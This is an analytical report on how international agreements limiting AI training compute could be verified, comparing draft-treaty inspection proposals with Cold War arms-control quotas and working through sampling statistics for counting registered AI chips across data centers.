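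Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said there were no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to RT's Russian news report *Рябков* (2026).

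In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposed that the three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could help monitor a freeze on silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Other governments could verify the warhead pledge only with new declarations and inspectors to check them.

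## Proposals to inspect AI data centers, 2023–2026

No agreement in force allows one country to inspect another's AI data centers, but researchers have been designing such inspections since at least 2023, often modeling them on arms control treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for policing international limits on AI. Seven included on-site inspectors, and six included challenge inspections of suspicious places. A draft agreement published in November 2025 also set a yearly maximum number of inspections.

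### A draft with a cap of 20

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would start with the United States and China and ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Training is the computation that creates or changes an AI model, while running a finished model is called inference.

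The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Countries would have to place every cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared site. They would have 120 days to do this and to submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, much as an empty SS-20 canister counted as a missile under the INF Treaty.

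These declared sites have no quota because verification there would be continuous. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, backed by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also have some of the declared computing work rerun to check whether the results matched. If doubt remained about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The American monitors at Votkinsk, by contrast, watched the factory gate and did not work inside.

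The draft would require each country to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The INF Treaty instead set a quota for inspections of declared sites and had no challenge inspections. Under the draft, an inspection would need credible information about dangerous AI activity at a particular place, so inspectors would not choose sites at random. The host would have 24 hours to let the team in, and during that time other countries could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

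A challenge inspection would also need the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, and the host would also have to approve the inspectors. In the test-ban talks, negotiators hoped a quota would persuade the Soviet Union to give up its veto. The draft treaty has both a quota and a veto, which would leave inspections weakest between the two countries that most need to check on each other. Blocking a visit would arouse suspicion, however, and both countries could continue to collect their own intelligence under the draft.

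### Counting chips and checking what they compute

Inspectors at a data center could be asked to count the chips and compare the total with the declaration, to find out whether the operator is using the chips for something the agreement bans, or both. An accurate count would give inspectors little information about use, because the operator can switch chips from inference to training without moving them.

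A banned training run could also finish very quickly. The first two columns of figures below come from Scher and colleagues, who assumed the chips would run at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision format. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten and applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the draft's training limit | Target date for monitoring | Can satellites pick it out? |
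|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 | yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 | yes, mainly by its cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | no, it fits in a 12-meter container |

Twenty visits a year to one site would be about 18 days apart on average. In that time, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run, and one of 10,000 could complete more than ten. An inspector who arrived after a missile was reloaded could still open the silo and find the warheads. But a training run does not change the chips, and the operator can copy the resulting model elsewhere.

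*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to make AI chips hold lasting evidence of a violation, as a loaded missile does. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of its memory, which during training holds part of the model. The operator would also keep a detailed record of every training run, including its data and settings. An inspector could later check the snapshots against the record and repeat small segments of the run to see whether the results matched. Since a large run spreads a model over many chips, inspectors could learn a good deal from a random sample of them.

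Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify gaps in this plan in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue of verification methods. They say it is unclear whether a cheat could invent a false record that fits the snapshots. The repeated segments would also have to run in a data center that both sides trusted, and building one could take years because either side might suspect hidden weaknesses in the chips. They estimate that developing the ability to repeat segments of a run would take one to five years.

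### Occasional visits or permanent monitors

For the simpler job of counting chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a method that needs no new technology. Countries would declare the data centers that hold their AI chips, keep a register of the chips, and let inspectors confirm that a random sample was present. If visits were too rare to catch chips being moved and used elsewhere, the two sides could add cameras and guarded exits. Their catalogue estimates that inspections could begin within a year, while chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away. It sets no annual number of visits. The draft agreement that Scher helped write a year later made continuous monitoring the rule.

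Belfield (2024) would ask much less of inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The new agency's inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and look at randomly chosen chips or racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. They would need to check only whether anyone had tampered with the features that let the agency monitor the chips remotely, not what the chips were computing. Belfield hopes this would protect trade secrets. Concern about trade secrets led the American pharmaceutical industry to lobby against inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

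Belfield also proposes random audits of a chip register, and argues that checking a sample would probably be enough because a data center for the most advanced training needs so many chips. This holds for large-scale diversion, but the same audit would be much less likely to catch a smuggler who took a few hundred chips from a register of millions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Periodic visits are not one of the main methods. Three layers rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge that each layer, if fully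 built, could verify compliance by itself. But a state could probably get around the equipment until engineers have solved a long list of problems, and nobody knows how well the methods that rely on people would work against a government determined to hide something.

The case for permanent monitors rests on the weak security of present chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop security features that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret. After that, they would allow remote monitoring to replace much of the human presence. The occasional visits Belfield proposes depend on the same kind of feature, because an inspector can use intact monitoring equipment to check the months since the last visit only if the host could not have fooled or reset it. The two proposals differ mostly over the years before such chips exist. They also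 have different targets, since Belfield mainly wants assurance that companies report their largest training runs, while Scher and colleagues' draft has to stop governments from training even medium-sized models in secret.

Permanent monitoring also has drawbacks that visits would reduce. Foreign inspectors would spend years near valuable models and customers' data, and some data centers serve armed forces or intelligence agencies. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This may be the only way to get governments to agree, but a state that wanted to hide something would have good reason to put it in a military data center.

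According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), simpler visits are possible now, but their main weaknesses are the large amount of labor they need and the gaps between them. The paper also describes a stricter standard from earlier work on AI auditing, which combines short-notice inspections with destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring to catch active deception. The standard's developers did not consider it feasible yet.

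### How many sites and how many chips

INF inspectors had about 130 Soviet sites to check, and CFE inspectors had 3,406 objects of verification. For AI chips, there is no complete list to sample from. The research group Epoch AI has traced the chips as far as public evidence allows, and Koopmanschap and Barten summarize its figures.

| Frontier AI chips worldwide | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.2 million | 100% |
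| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Not traced to a company, attributed to China | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Not traced to a company, other owners | 3.4 million | 17% |
| In data centers that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 million | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others because it counts chips by location instead of by owner. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, and governments presumably know of more. Still, inspectors choosing a site need to know where the chips are, not just who bought them.

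The stock is also growing quickly. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions. The two counts may not cover the same chips, but a stock that grows several-fold in about two years would make any register out of date within months. Even an honest country would hold chips missing from its last 90-day update, and inspectors would need a rule for telling new deliveries from hidden chips.

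The number of sites is less certain. A 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten use estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It counted all data centers, most of which were not built for AI, and probably missed some in China. The same study estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers drew more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. All 20.2 million chips would fill about 200 sites at 100,000 chips per site, or about 2,000 sites at 10,000 chips per site.

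Scher and colleagues fitted a curve to data on known AI supercomputers and concluded that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips. They therefore propose monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, and expect to need two years to register clusters of between 16 and 100. The treaty text, however, gives countries only 120 days to declare every cluster of more than 16. The first registers would probably be incomplete even if every government were honest, and inspectors who found a small undeclared cluster could not easily tell a late declaration from cheating.

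Small sites matter because many of them can work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 chips, split among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30 percent more than using one site, a government that wanted to cheat could afford it. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and a building that holds 5,000 of them can look ordinary.

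A program that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for finding data centers in satellite images recognized every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise predicts that governments would know of the large clusters under an agreement, while a violator might run small ones in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which would be enough to fill such sites.

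### Identifying a chip

Checks on exported chips are the closest thing today to AI chip inspections. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send officials to see whether exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose a procedure for these visits. The company would first send an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. The inspectors would then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the records, and photograph what they checked.

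The records are often the weak point. Export filings show how many chips a company has received in total, but not how many are on site today. One approval program for foreign data centers requires operators to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, which is closer to a treaty declaration. The general rules do not require such logs.

Serial numbers can also mislead inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group had already shipped the real servers and showed inspectors replicas that did not work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that equipment works and look for signs of tampering with labels. A stronger but slower test uses the secret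 cryptographic key built into advanced AI chips, which lets a chip prove its identity when it is switched on. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and using this test for confirmation.

The time needed to check each chip limits how much inspectors can learn from a visit. If two inspectors working together needed one minute to find a chip, read its number and match it to the list, a team of ten, the largest that the INF Treaty allowed for a short-notice inspection, could check 300 chips an hour and 7,200 in 24 hours. That would be about 7 percent of the chips at a site with 100,000. If inspectors also had to open servers or test whether each chip worked, they would check far fewer.

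Avellar and Grunewald also describe a way to sample chips without visiting any site. The bureau would pick serial numbers at random from a register and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Because the sample would come from the whole register, inspectors would not have to choose a site first. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centers already replace failed chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. An owner could still send in a fake or switch serial numbers, and the bureau has no central register. Between two rival powers, the method would also need neutral collection points, since neither would readily hand its chips to the other's embassy.

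Another option is to check every chip remotely. A chip would answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay would set an upper limit on its distance from them. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and a determined operator might disguise the delay. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require exported chips to have some form of location check.

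Avellar and Grunewald rate physical visits, return requests and remote location checks as highly effective, but consider visits too costly for routine use. The bureau has a small budget for its task, though the Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. They would reserve visits for high-risk exports and cases where another method had raised a suspicion, and let private auditors accredited by the bureau carry out some of them. No such accreditation exists yet. Following chips that foreign companies have resold may also require formal agreements with those companies' governments. A treaty quota would at least establish in advance the right to a set number of visits.

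The proposals also warn against relying on visits to known sites. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to judge each country on a wider range of information.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Governments are still far from negotiating inspections. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed,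 according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that there was no political will for their agreement yet and sketched a gradual approach. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, then exchange confidential information once a year, including data center locations and capacities. They would test verification methods and accept binding limits only in later stages. Belfield thought it more likely that an inspection agency would begin among American allies without China, because Beijing objects to the chip export controls and Washington suspects it of espionage. Progress could also be slow. The IAEA did not adopt its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

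## What a fixed number of visits does to a two-stage count of AI chips

To estimate how many of a country's registered AI chips were in its data centers, inspectors would take a two-stage sample, choosing sites first and then chips at each site. An inspection quota limits the number of sites they can choose but not the number of chips. No AI agreement sets such a quota, so the following calculations apply quotas from real treaties to an imaginary country whose figures are meant to be plausible.

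The country has declared 200 data centers with 20,000 chips each, or 4 million chips in all, and has handed over a register of serial numbers. At each site they visit, inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. Overall, 95 percent of the registered chips are actually where they should be, and the share typically differs from site to site by about 5 percentage points. Inspectors don't know either figure and have to estimate the overall share from what they find.

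### Error from sites and error from chips

Their estimate is the average share of chips found at the sites they visited. It will be somewhat wrong because they saw only some of the sites, and only some of the chips at each. If all sites are the same size, the variance of the estimate, which is its average squared error, is

(1 − *n*/*N*) *Sb*²/*n* + (1 − *m*/*M*) *Sw*²/(*nm*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
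|---|---|---|
| *N* | declared sites | 200 |
| *n* | sites visited | 18 |
| *M* | registered chips at each site | 20,000 |
| *m* | chips checked at each visited site | 100 |
| *Sb*² | variance between sites in the share of chips present | 25 |
| *Sw*² | variance between chips at the same site, averaged over all sites | 450 |

This is a textbook formula, and the lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) give it in nearly the same form. The first term is the error from visiting only some sites, and the second is the error from checking only some chips. The factor 1 − *n*/*N* falls to zero if inspectors visit every site, and 1 − *m*/*M* falls to zero if they check every chip.

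The variances are in squared percentage points, so *Sb*² is 5², or 25. If a chip scores 100 when present and 0 when missing, and 95 percent are present, the variance among all 4 million chips is 95 × 5, or 475. Junker (2010), in *Clustered Sampling Examples*, explains how to split such a total into variance between groups and variance within them. Subtracting the 25 between sites leaves 450 within sites, which is *Sw*².

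With New START's quota of 18 visits and 100 chips checked per site, the variance is

0.91 × 25/18 + 0.995 × 450/1,800 = 1.264 + 0.249 = 1.513.

The square root, 1.23 percentage points, is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Most of the error comes from the choice of sites, and checking more chips at each site cannot reduce that part. The table gives the standard error for other plans, in percentage points.

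| Chips checked per site | 18 visits | 36 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.94 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.76 |
| all 20,000 | 1.12 | 0.75 |

A team that checks 300 chips an hour needs 20 minutes for 100 chips, more than three hours for 1,000 and 67 hours for all 20,000. With 18 visits, checking all 20,000 chips at each site instead of 100 lowers the standard error by only about a tenth of a point. Doubling the visits while checking only 100 chips at each site lowers it by 0.4 points.

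Checking more chips helps so little because chips at the same site tend to be alike. Junker gives the example of a school district where pupils with limited English live near one another. Testing all 500 pupils in five schools there gives about the same precision as testing 100 pupils drawn from the whole district. Snijders (2001), in *Sampling*, calls the ratio of the two variances the design effect and calculates it as 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. For the imaginary country, ρ is 25/475, or about 0.05. The design effect is then 6.2, so 1,800 chips from 18 sites give inspectors about as much information as 290 chips drawn from the whole register. Checking 18,000 chips at the same sites would raise that figure only to about 340.

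### Spending more money under a quota

Without a quota, inspectors could trade chips per site against sites. *Two-stage cluster random sampling*, a textbook chapter, gives the best number of chips to check at each site as

*m* = (*Sw*/*Sb*) × √(*c*₁/*c*₂),

where *c*₁ is the cost of going to a site and *c*₂ the cost of checking one chip there. Suppose a visit costs $50,000, which is within the range the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1990 for short-notice inspections, and opening a server to test a chip costs $50. The formula then gives 134 chips per site. A budget of about $1 million pays for 18 such visits.

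Snijders points out that the best number of chips to check per site does not depend on the budget. If inspectors received a second million dollars, they should check the same 134 chips at twice as many sites. Under a quota of 18 visits, they could spend the money only on checking more chips at each site.

| Budget | Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 18 visits, 134 chips each | 1.20 points |
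| $2 million, no quota | 36 visits, 134 chips each | 0.81 points |
| $2 million, quota of 18 | 18 visits, about 1,270 chips each | 1.13 points |

The quota therefore wastes most of the second million. If a government negotiating a chip treaty wanted an accurate total, it would gain more from a few extra visits than from the right to examine more chips per visit. The exception is a treaty that allows only very short visits. If inspectors had time to check only ten chips per site, sampling chips would cause about twice as much error as sampling sites.

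### Telling an honest shortfall from a dishonest one

In the example, inspectors who make 18 visits and check 100 chips at each could be 95 percent confident that the true share lies within about 2.6 percentage points of their estimate. The margin is slightly more than twice the standard error because 18 sites give a rough estimate of how much sites differ. On a register of 4 million chips, that margin equals about 104,000 chips. In about three hours, that many Nvidia H100s could complete a training run large enough to be banned under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

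Even in an honest country, some registered chips would be out for repair or in transit. Suppose an honest country would have 97 percent in place, while the imaginary country has moved another 2 percent, or 80,000 chips, to a secret site. If inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest country, they can raise an alarm only when their estimate of the share in place falls below about 95 percent.

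| Plan | Chance of an alarm if 80,000 chips are at a secret site |
|---|---|
| 18 visits, 100 chips each | 49% |
| 18 visits, 1,000 chips each | 55% |
| 36 visits, 100 chips each | 78% |

These odds assume that errors follow a bell curve and that inspectors know the standard error. In practice they would have to estimate it from their visits. The simplest method is to divide the variance of the 18 site results by 18 and take the square root. Jeff (2003), in a post to an email list for users of the statistics program Stata, shows that this overstates the error because it ignores that inspectors have already seen part of the population. In the example it would give about 1.28 points instead of 1.23, a small mistake on the cautious side.

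The formula also treats the 18 visits as if they all took place on the same day. Over a year, chips can move between sites, or leave a site and return, much as crews could reload missiles between inspections in Edenburn and Trost's study.

### When the missing chips are in a few places

The spread of 5 points between sites matters more than any other figure in the example, and the host partly controls it. That spread could arise if half the sites lacked 10 percent of their chips and the other half were complete. The host could widen it by taking the same 200,000 chips from fewer sites.

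| Where the 200,000 missing chips come from | Spread between sites | Standard error with 18 visits, 100 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sites each lack a tenth of their chips | 5 points | 1.23 points |
| 20 sites each lack half | 15 points | 3.40 points |
| 10 sites are empty | 22 points | 4.91 points |

If ten sites are empty and the rest are full, checking one chip shows whether a site is empty or full, so checking a second there adds no information. All the uncertainty comes from the choice of sites. There is a 38 percent chance that 18 random visits would miss all ten empty sites. Inspectors would then find every chip they asked for and estimate that 100 percent were present. Because all 18 results were identical, they would calculate a standard error of zero.

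An estimate from a small number of sites is therefore least trustworthy when a state has concentrated its cheating. Ten empty data centers would probably be noticed in other ways, for instance from their power use or cooling, which satellites can observe at large sites. But ten sites that had replaced their registered chips with older ones would be harder to notice.

### Sites of different sizes

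Data centers vary greatly in size, so the formula for equal sites does not apply to them. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter (2015), in *Effects of Cluster Sizes on Variance Components in Two-stage Sampling*, found that differences in group size strongly affect how the variance divides between groups and items. Suppose the 200 sites hold 3.95 million chips, divided as follows.

| Group | Sites | Chips per site | Share of all chips |
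|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 10 | 200,000 | 51% |
| Medium | 40 | 30,000 | 30% |
| Small | 150 | 5,000 | 19% |

If every site had the same chance of a visit, inspectors would again have a 38 percent chance of seeing none of the ten largest, which hold half the chips. Averaging the results across sites would also be misleading if a site's size were related to its honesty, or just to its record-keeping. *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* (2020) studies this problem, where a group's size is related to the quantity being measured. If the largest sites had 99 percent of their chips, the medium ones 95 and the small ones 85, the true national share would be 95 percent, but the plain average over sites would be 88 percent. Inspectors who used that average would report about 486,000 missing chips when only 192,500 were missing.

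They could avoid this by weighting each site by its number of chips, or by choosing sites with probability proportional to size. *Two-stage cluster random sampling* recommends the second method when groups differ in size. With 18 different sites chosen that way, inspectors would visit an average of 9.1 of the largest sites, 5.5 medium ones and 3.4 small ones.

A stratified sample can reach nearly the same balance without leaving it to chance. If inspectors visit all ten of the largest sites, they remove the site-sampling error for half the country's chips. They can split the other eight visits roughly in proportion to the remaining chips, with five to medium sites and three to small ones. If each group has the same 5-point spread and inspectors sample 100 chips per visit, the standard error of the national share is 0.97 points.

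The odds of catching a false declaration are lower in the other two groups. If 10 percent of the declarations in each group are false, five visits have a 43 percent chance of finding at least one of the four falsely declared medium sites, and three visits have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one of the 15 falsely declared small sites.

A host that knew inspectors always visited the ten largest sites would not take chips from those sites. To hide 100,000 chips, the host could take half the chips from one of the largest sites, 25,000 from each of four medium sites, or all the chips from 20 small ones. The table compares visiting all ten of the largest sites with a plan that picks six of them at random and spreads the other visits more widely.

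| Visits to largest, medium and small sites | Standard error | Chips gone from 1 largest site | From 4 medium sites | From 20 small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 and 3 | 0.97 points | 100% | 43% | 35% |
| 6, 7 and 5 | 1.08 points | 60% | 55% | 52% |

A host that hid the chips in the safest place would face a 35 percent chance of detection under the first plan and 52 percent under the second, but the second plan would give a slightly less accurate total. With only 18 visits, inspectors would have to decide whether they cared more about an accurate total or about deterring a large diversion. They could publish the second plan without weakening it as long as they kept the sites they selected secret.

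Dividing the sites further soon uses up the quota. If inspectors split the small sites into three regions, they could make only one visit per region. *Two-stage Cluster Sampling* notes that stratified samples need at least two sites in each stratum to estimate the variance. Inspectors cannot tell from a single visit whether the site was typical of its region. Even with all three visits in one group, a 95 percent margin would be more than four standard errors wide, because three results give little information about how much 150 sites differ. The eight visits left after the largest sites could support at most four strata of two visits each.

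However, inspectors do not need to check two chips at every site they visit. If they visit several sites in a stratum, they can estimate the overall error by comparing the sites' results. New START's rule of one warhead count per base therefore did not cause the same problem.

### Separate quotas for separate kinds of site

New START had separate annual quotas of ten Type One visits, to bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two visits, to other sites. A side could not use an unused visit of one type for the other. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* counts the two types separately. In October 2012 the United States had one Type One visit and three Type Two visits left, so it could inspect only one more missile, submarine or bomber base that treaty year.

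A chip treaty could copy this by reserving ten visits for the largest sites and eight for all the others. For the imaginary country, that happens to match the plan of visiting all ten of the largest sites. But it would rule out the plan with six, seven and five visits, because inspectors could not move four visits to the smaller sites. The split would also fit less well as the country built more large sites. If the number of largest sites grew from 10 to 30 and the other groups stayed the same, the largest would hold about three-quarters of the chips. Dividing the 18 visits in proportion to chips would then put about 14 at the largest sites, but the treaty would allow only ten.

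Copying the military distinction literally would weaken the count more. Type One visits would go to working data centers and Type Two visits to warehouses, repair shops and closed sites, leaving only ten of the 18 visits for the 200 working data centers. In the equal-sized example, the standard error would rise from 1.23 to 1.68 points, and the chance of finding at least one of 20 false declarations would fall from 86 to 66 percent.

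Still, a separate quota would have some reason behind it, because without one inspectors might use every visit on the largest data centers, and a host could store undeclared chips in its warehouses with little fear of a visit. A more flexible rule would guarantee a minimum number of visits to each kind of site and let inspectors choose where to make the rest.

### The treaties' quotas on the same 200 sites

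The table applies the treaties' quotas to the 200 equal-sized data centers. The two detection columns are calculated for inspectors who choose sites at random, never repeat one within the period, and recognize a false declaration when they visit. The last column gives the standard error for the share of chips in place, assuming the original 5-point spread and 100 chips per visit.

| Rule | Visits | Finds at least one of 20 false sites | Finds a single false site | Standard error |
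|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, last five years; New START, Type One only | 10 | 66% | 5% | 1.68 points |
| INF, years four to eight; START I, data-update and suspect-site visits | 15 | 81% | 7.5% | 1.36 points |
| New START, both types | 18 | 86% | 9% | 1.23 points |
| INF, first three years; CFE, during reductions | 20 | 89% | 10% | 1.16 points |
| CFE, long-term rate | 30 | 97% | 15% | 0.93 points |
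| CFE, first 120 days | 40 | 99% | 20% | 0.78 points |

All the rows are annual except the last, which covers four months. For declarations that are 10 percent false, the results are close to those in SIPRI's table for the CFE Treaty, which gives 65 percent for 10 visits, 88 percent for 20 and 99 percent for 40. SIPRI was considering about 1,500 Warsaw Pact units.

Inspectors could detect widespread false declarations within two years under every quota in the table. If the declarations for the same 20 sites stayed false, even ten visits a year would give inspectors an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of them in that time.

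Inspectors would also need to check enough chips at each site to detect a false declaration. If each of the 20 false sites lacked only 1 percent of its declared chips, inspectors making 18 visits would have a 70 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip by checking 100 chips per site, and an 85 percent chance by checking 300. Checking every chip would raise that to only 86 percent, because there is a 14 percent chance that none of the visits would be to a false site. A single missing chip may have an innocent explanation, so in practice inspectors would need to find several before making an accusation.

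Inspectors would probably not choose every site at random. SIPRI recommends combining random sampling with cued sampling, in which intelligence about suspicious activity prompts the inspection, because intelligence can mislead. Cued visits count against the quota. If inspectors used six of New START's 18 visits to follow up tips and chose the other 12 sites at random, the random visits would have a 73 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 false sites, compared with 86 percent if all 18 were random. Good tips would more than make up for the difference. But inspectors should leave the cued sites out of their estimate of the national total, because they chose those sites expecting to find chips missing.

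None of these quotas would give a precise estimate of the total number of chips. Even the 40 visits of the CFE baseline would leave a margin of error of 1.6 points either way, or about 63,000 chips. To reach a standard error of half a point, inspectors would need 79 visits if they checked 100 chips per visit, or 68 if they checked 1,000.

The most useful precedent for counting is the INF Treaty's baseline inspections, which fell outside the annual quota. If inspectors visited all 200 data centers once and checked 100 chips at each, they would check 20,000 chips and have a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. If they instead checked 18,000 chips at 18 sites, the standard error would be 1.13 percentage points.

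New START's 18 visits could also cover a larger share of sites than the same number would here, because Russia had only 35. With the same 5-point spread between those sites, the error that remains however many chips inspectors check at each site would be 0.82 points instead of 1.12.

**A single false site.** No annual quota in the table is large enough to find a single false site reliably. With 18 random visits a year, inspectors would need eight years to have a better than even chance of finding one false site among 200, and a state could refill the site in the meantime. Only inspectors with a tip about the location would have good odds. The 20 challenge inspections a year in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let inspectors act on such tips, but they could not replace random visits for estimating a total.

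The CFE rule would adapt best if the number of data centers kept growing. Suppose the imaginary country doubled its sites to 400 and its chips to 8 million. With a fixed quota of 18 visits, the standard error as a share of all chips would barely change, rising from 1.23 to 1.26 percentage points, but the error in chips would double, from about 49,000 to about 100,000. Under the long-term CFE rate, the quota would rise from 30 visits to 60, and the error would still grow, but only from about 37,000 chips to about 52,000.

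Inspectors could also check chips against a complete register instead of estimating a total. SIPRI noted that tags, or identifying marks on each weapon, turn a numerical limit into a ban on any untagged weapon, and a chip register could work the same way. Inspectors would draw serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, and they would also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the register. Any unlisted chip would be a violation, no matter how many chips the country had in total. If 1 percent of the chips at each of 20 sites were unlisted, 18 random visits that checked 300 chips each would have an 85 percent chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. The method depends on a complete register and on serial numbers that are hard to forge, and it would miss chips kept away from declared sites.

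## What notice, entry and repeat-visit rules do to the choice of AI sites

The odds calculated so far for 18 visits to the imaginary country's 200 data centers are based on inspectors being able to turn up at any site and find it as the host normally keeps it. The military treaties' procedures would not allow this. No AI agreement contains such procedures, so the calculations below apply the treaties' rules to the same country. Unless stated otherwise, each site has 20,000 registered chips, and 20 sites have false declarations.

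### The New START clock at a data center

Under New START, the host had at least 32 hours' notice before an inspection team landed. The table shows a visit in which each later step takes the longest time the treaty allowed.

| Hours after notice | Event | What a data center's host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The other side announces the visit and the point of entry | Move, swap or switch off chips at any site |
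| 32 | The team lands | The same |
| 36 | The team leader names the site | Rush chips into or out of that site for one hour |
| 37 | Pre-inspection restrictions begin | Change what the chips are computing, or erase records |
| 60 | The team reaches the site | Little, apart from delay |

Notice matters most for a ban on certain kinds of computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and 10,000 H100s could do that many operations in 28 hours. An operator that has received no notice knows that inspectors won't land for at least 32 hours, so it can safely start any run of up to 32 hours. Extra visits would not help, because each would come with the same notice. The last column gives the smallest cluster that could always finish a banned run before inspectors landed.

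| Treaty | Notice before landing | Cluster size, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| INF, START I | 16 hours | about 17,400 |
| New START | 32 hours | about 8,700 |
| CFE | 36 hours | about 7,700 |

A site could start and finish a training run after the team leader had named it for inspection. With 20,000 H100s, it would need 14 hours to reach the draft's limit, and could then copy the model elsewhere and still have ten hours to erase the records. New START's restrictions stopped crews from opening silos, but a data center's staff can change what a chip computes without touching it. To check how the chips had been used, inspectors would need the host to preserve its records from the moment of notice, and some way to tell whether it had, such as the memory snapshots that Shavit proposed.

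A chip count is easier to protect from changes made before inspectors arrive. Suppose a site lacks 2,000 of its declared chips, a tenth of the total, and the host has them waiting on trucks nearby. If 20 crews each took half an hour to install an eight-chip server, they would fill the gap in just over six hours. A freeze that began when the inspectors arrived would give the crews up to 24 hours. If it began within one hour, as under New START, they could install only 320 chips.

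A freeze at an AI site would have to cover deliveries as well as departures. New START's freeze mainly stopped missiles from leaving a base, because a host with too many would want to hide some. A host whose registered chips are missing would want to bring chips in. Guards at a missile base could also ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, but a chip fits in a bag, and searching every bag would be a heavy burden on a commercial site. The host might prefer a rule that covered only whole servers, which would leave loose chips unguarded.

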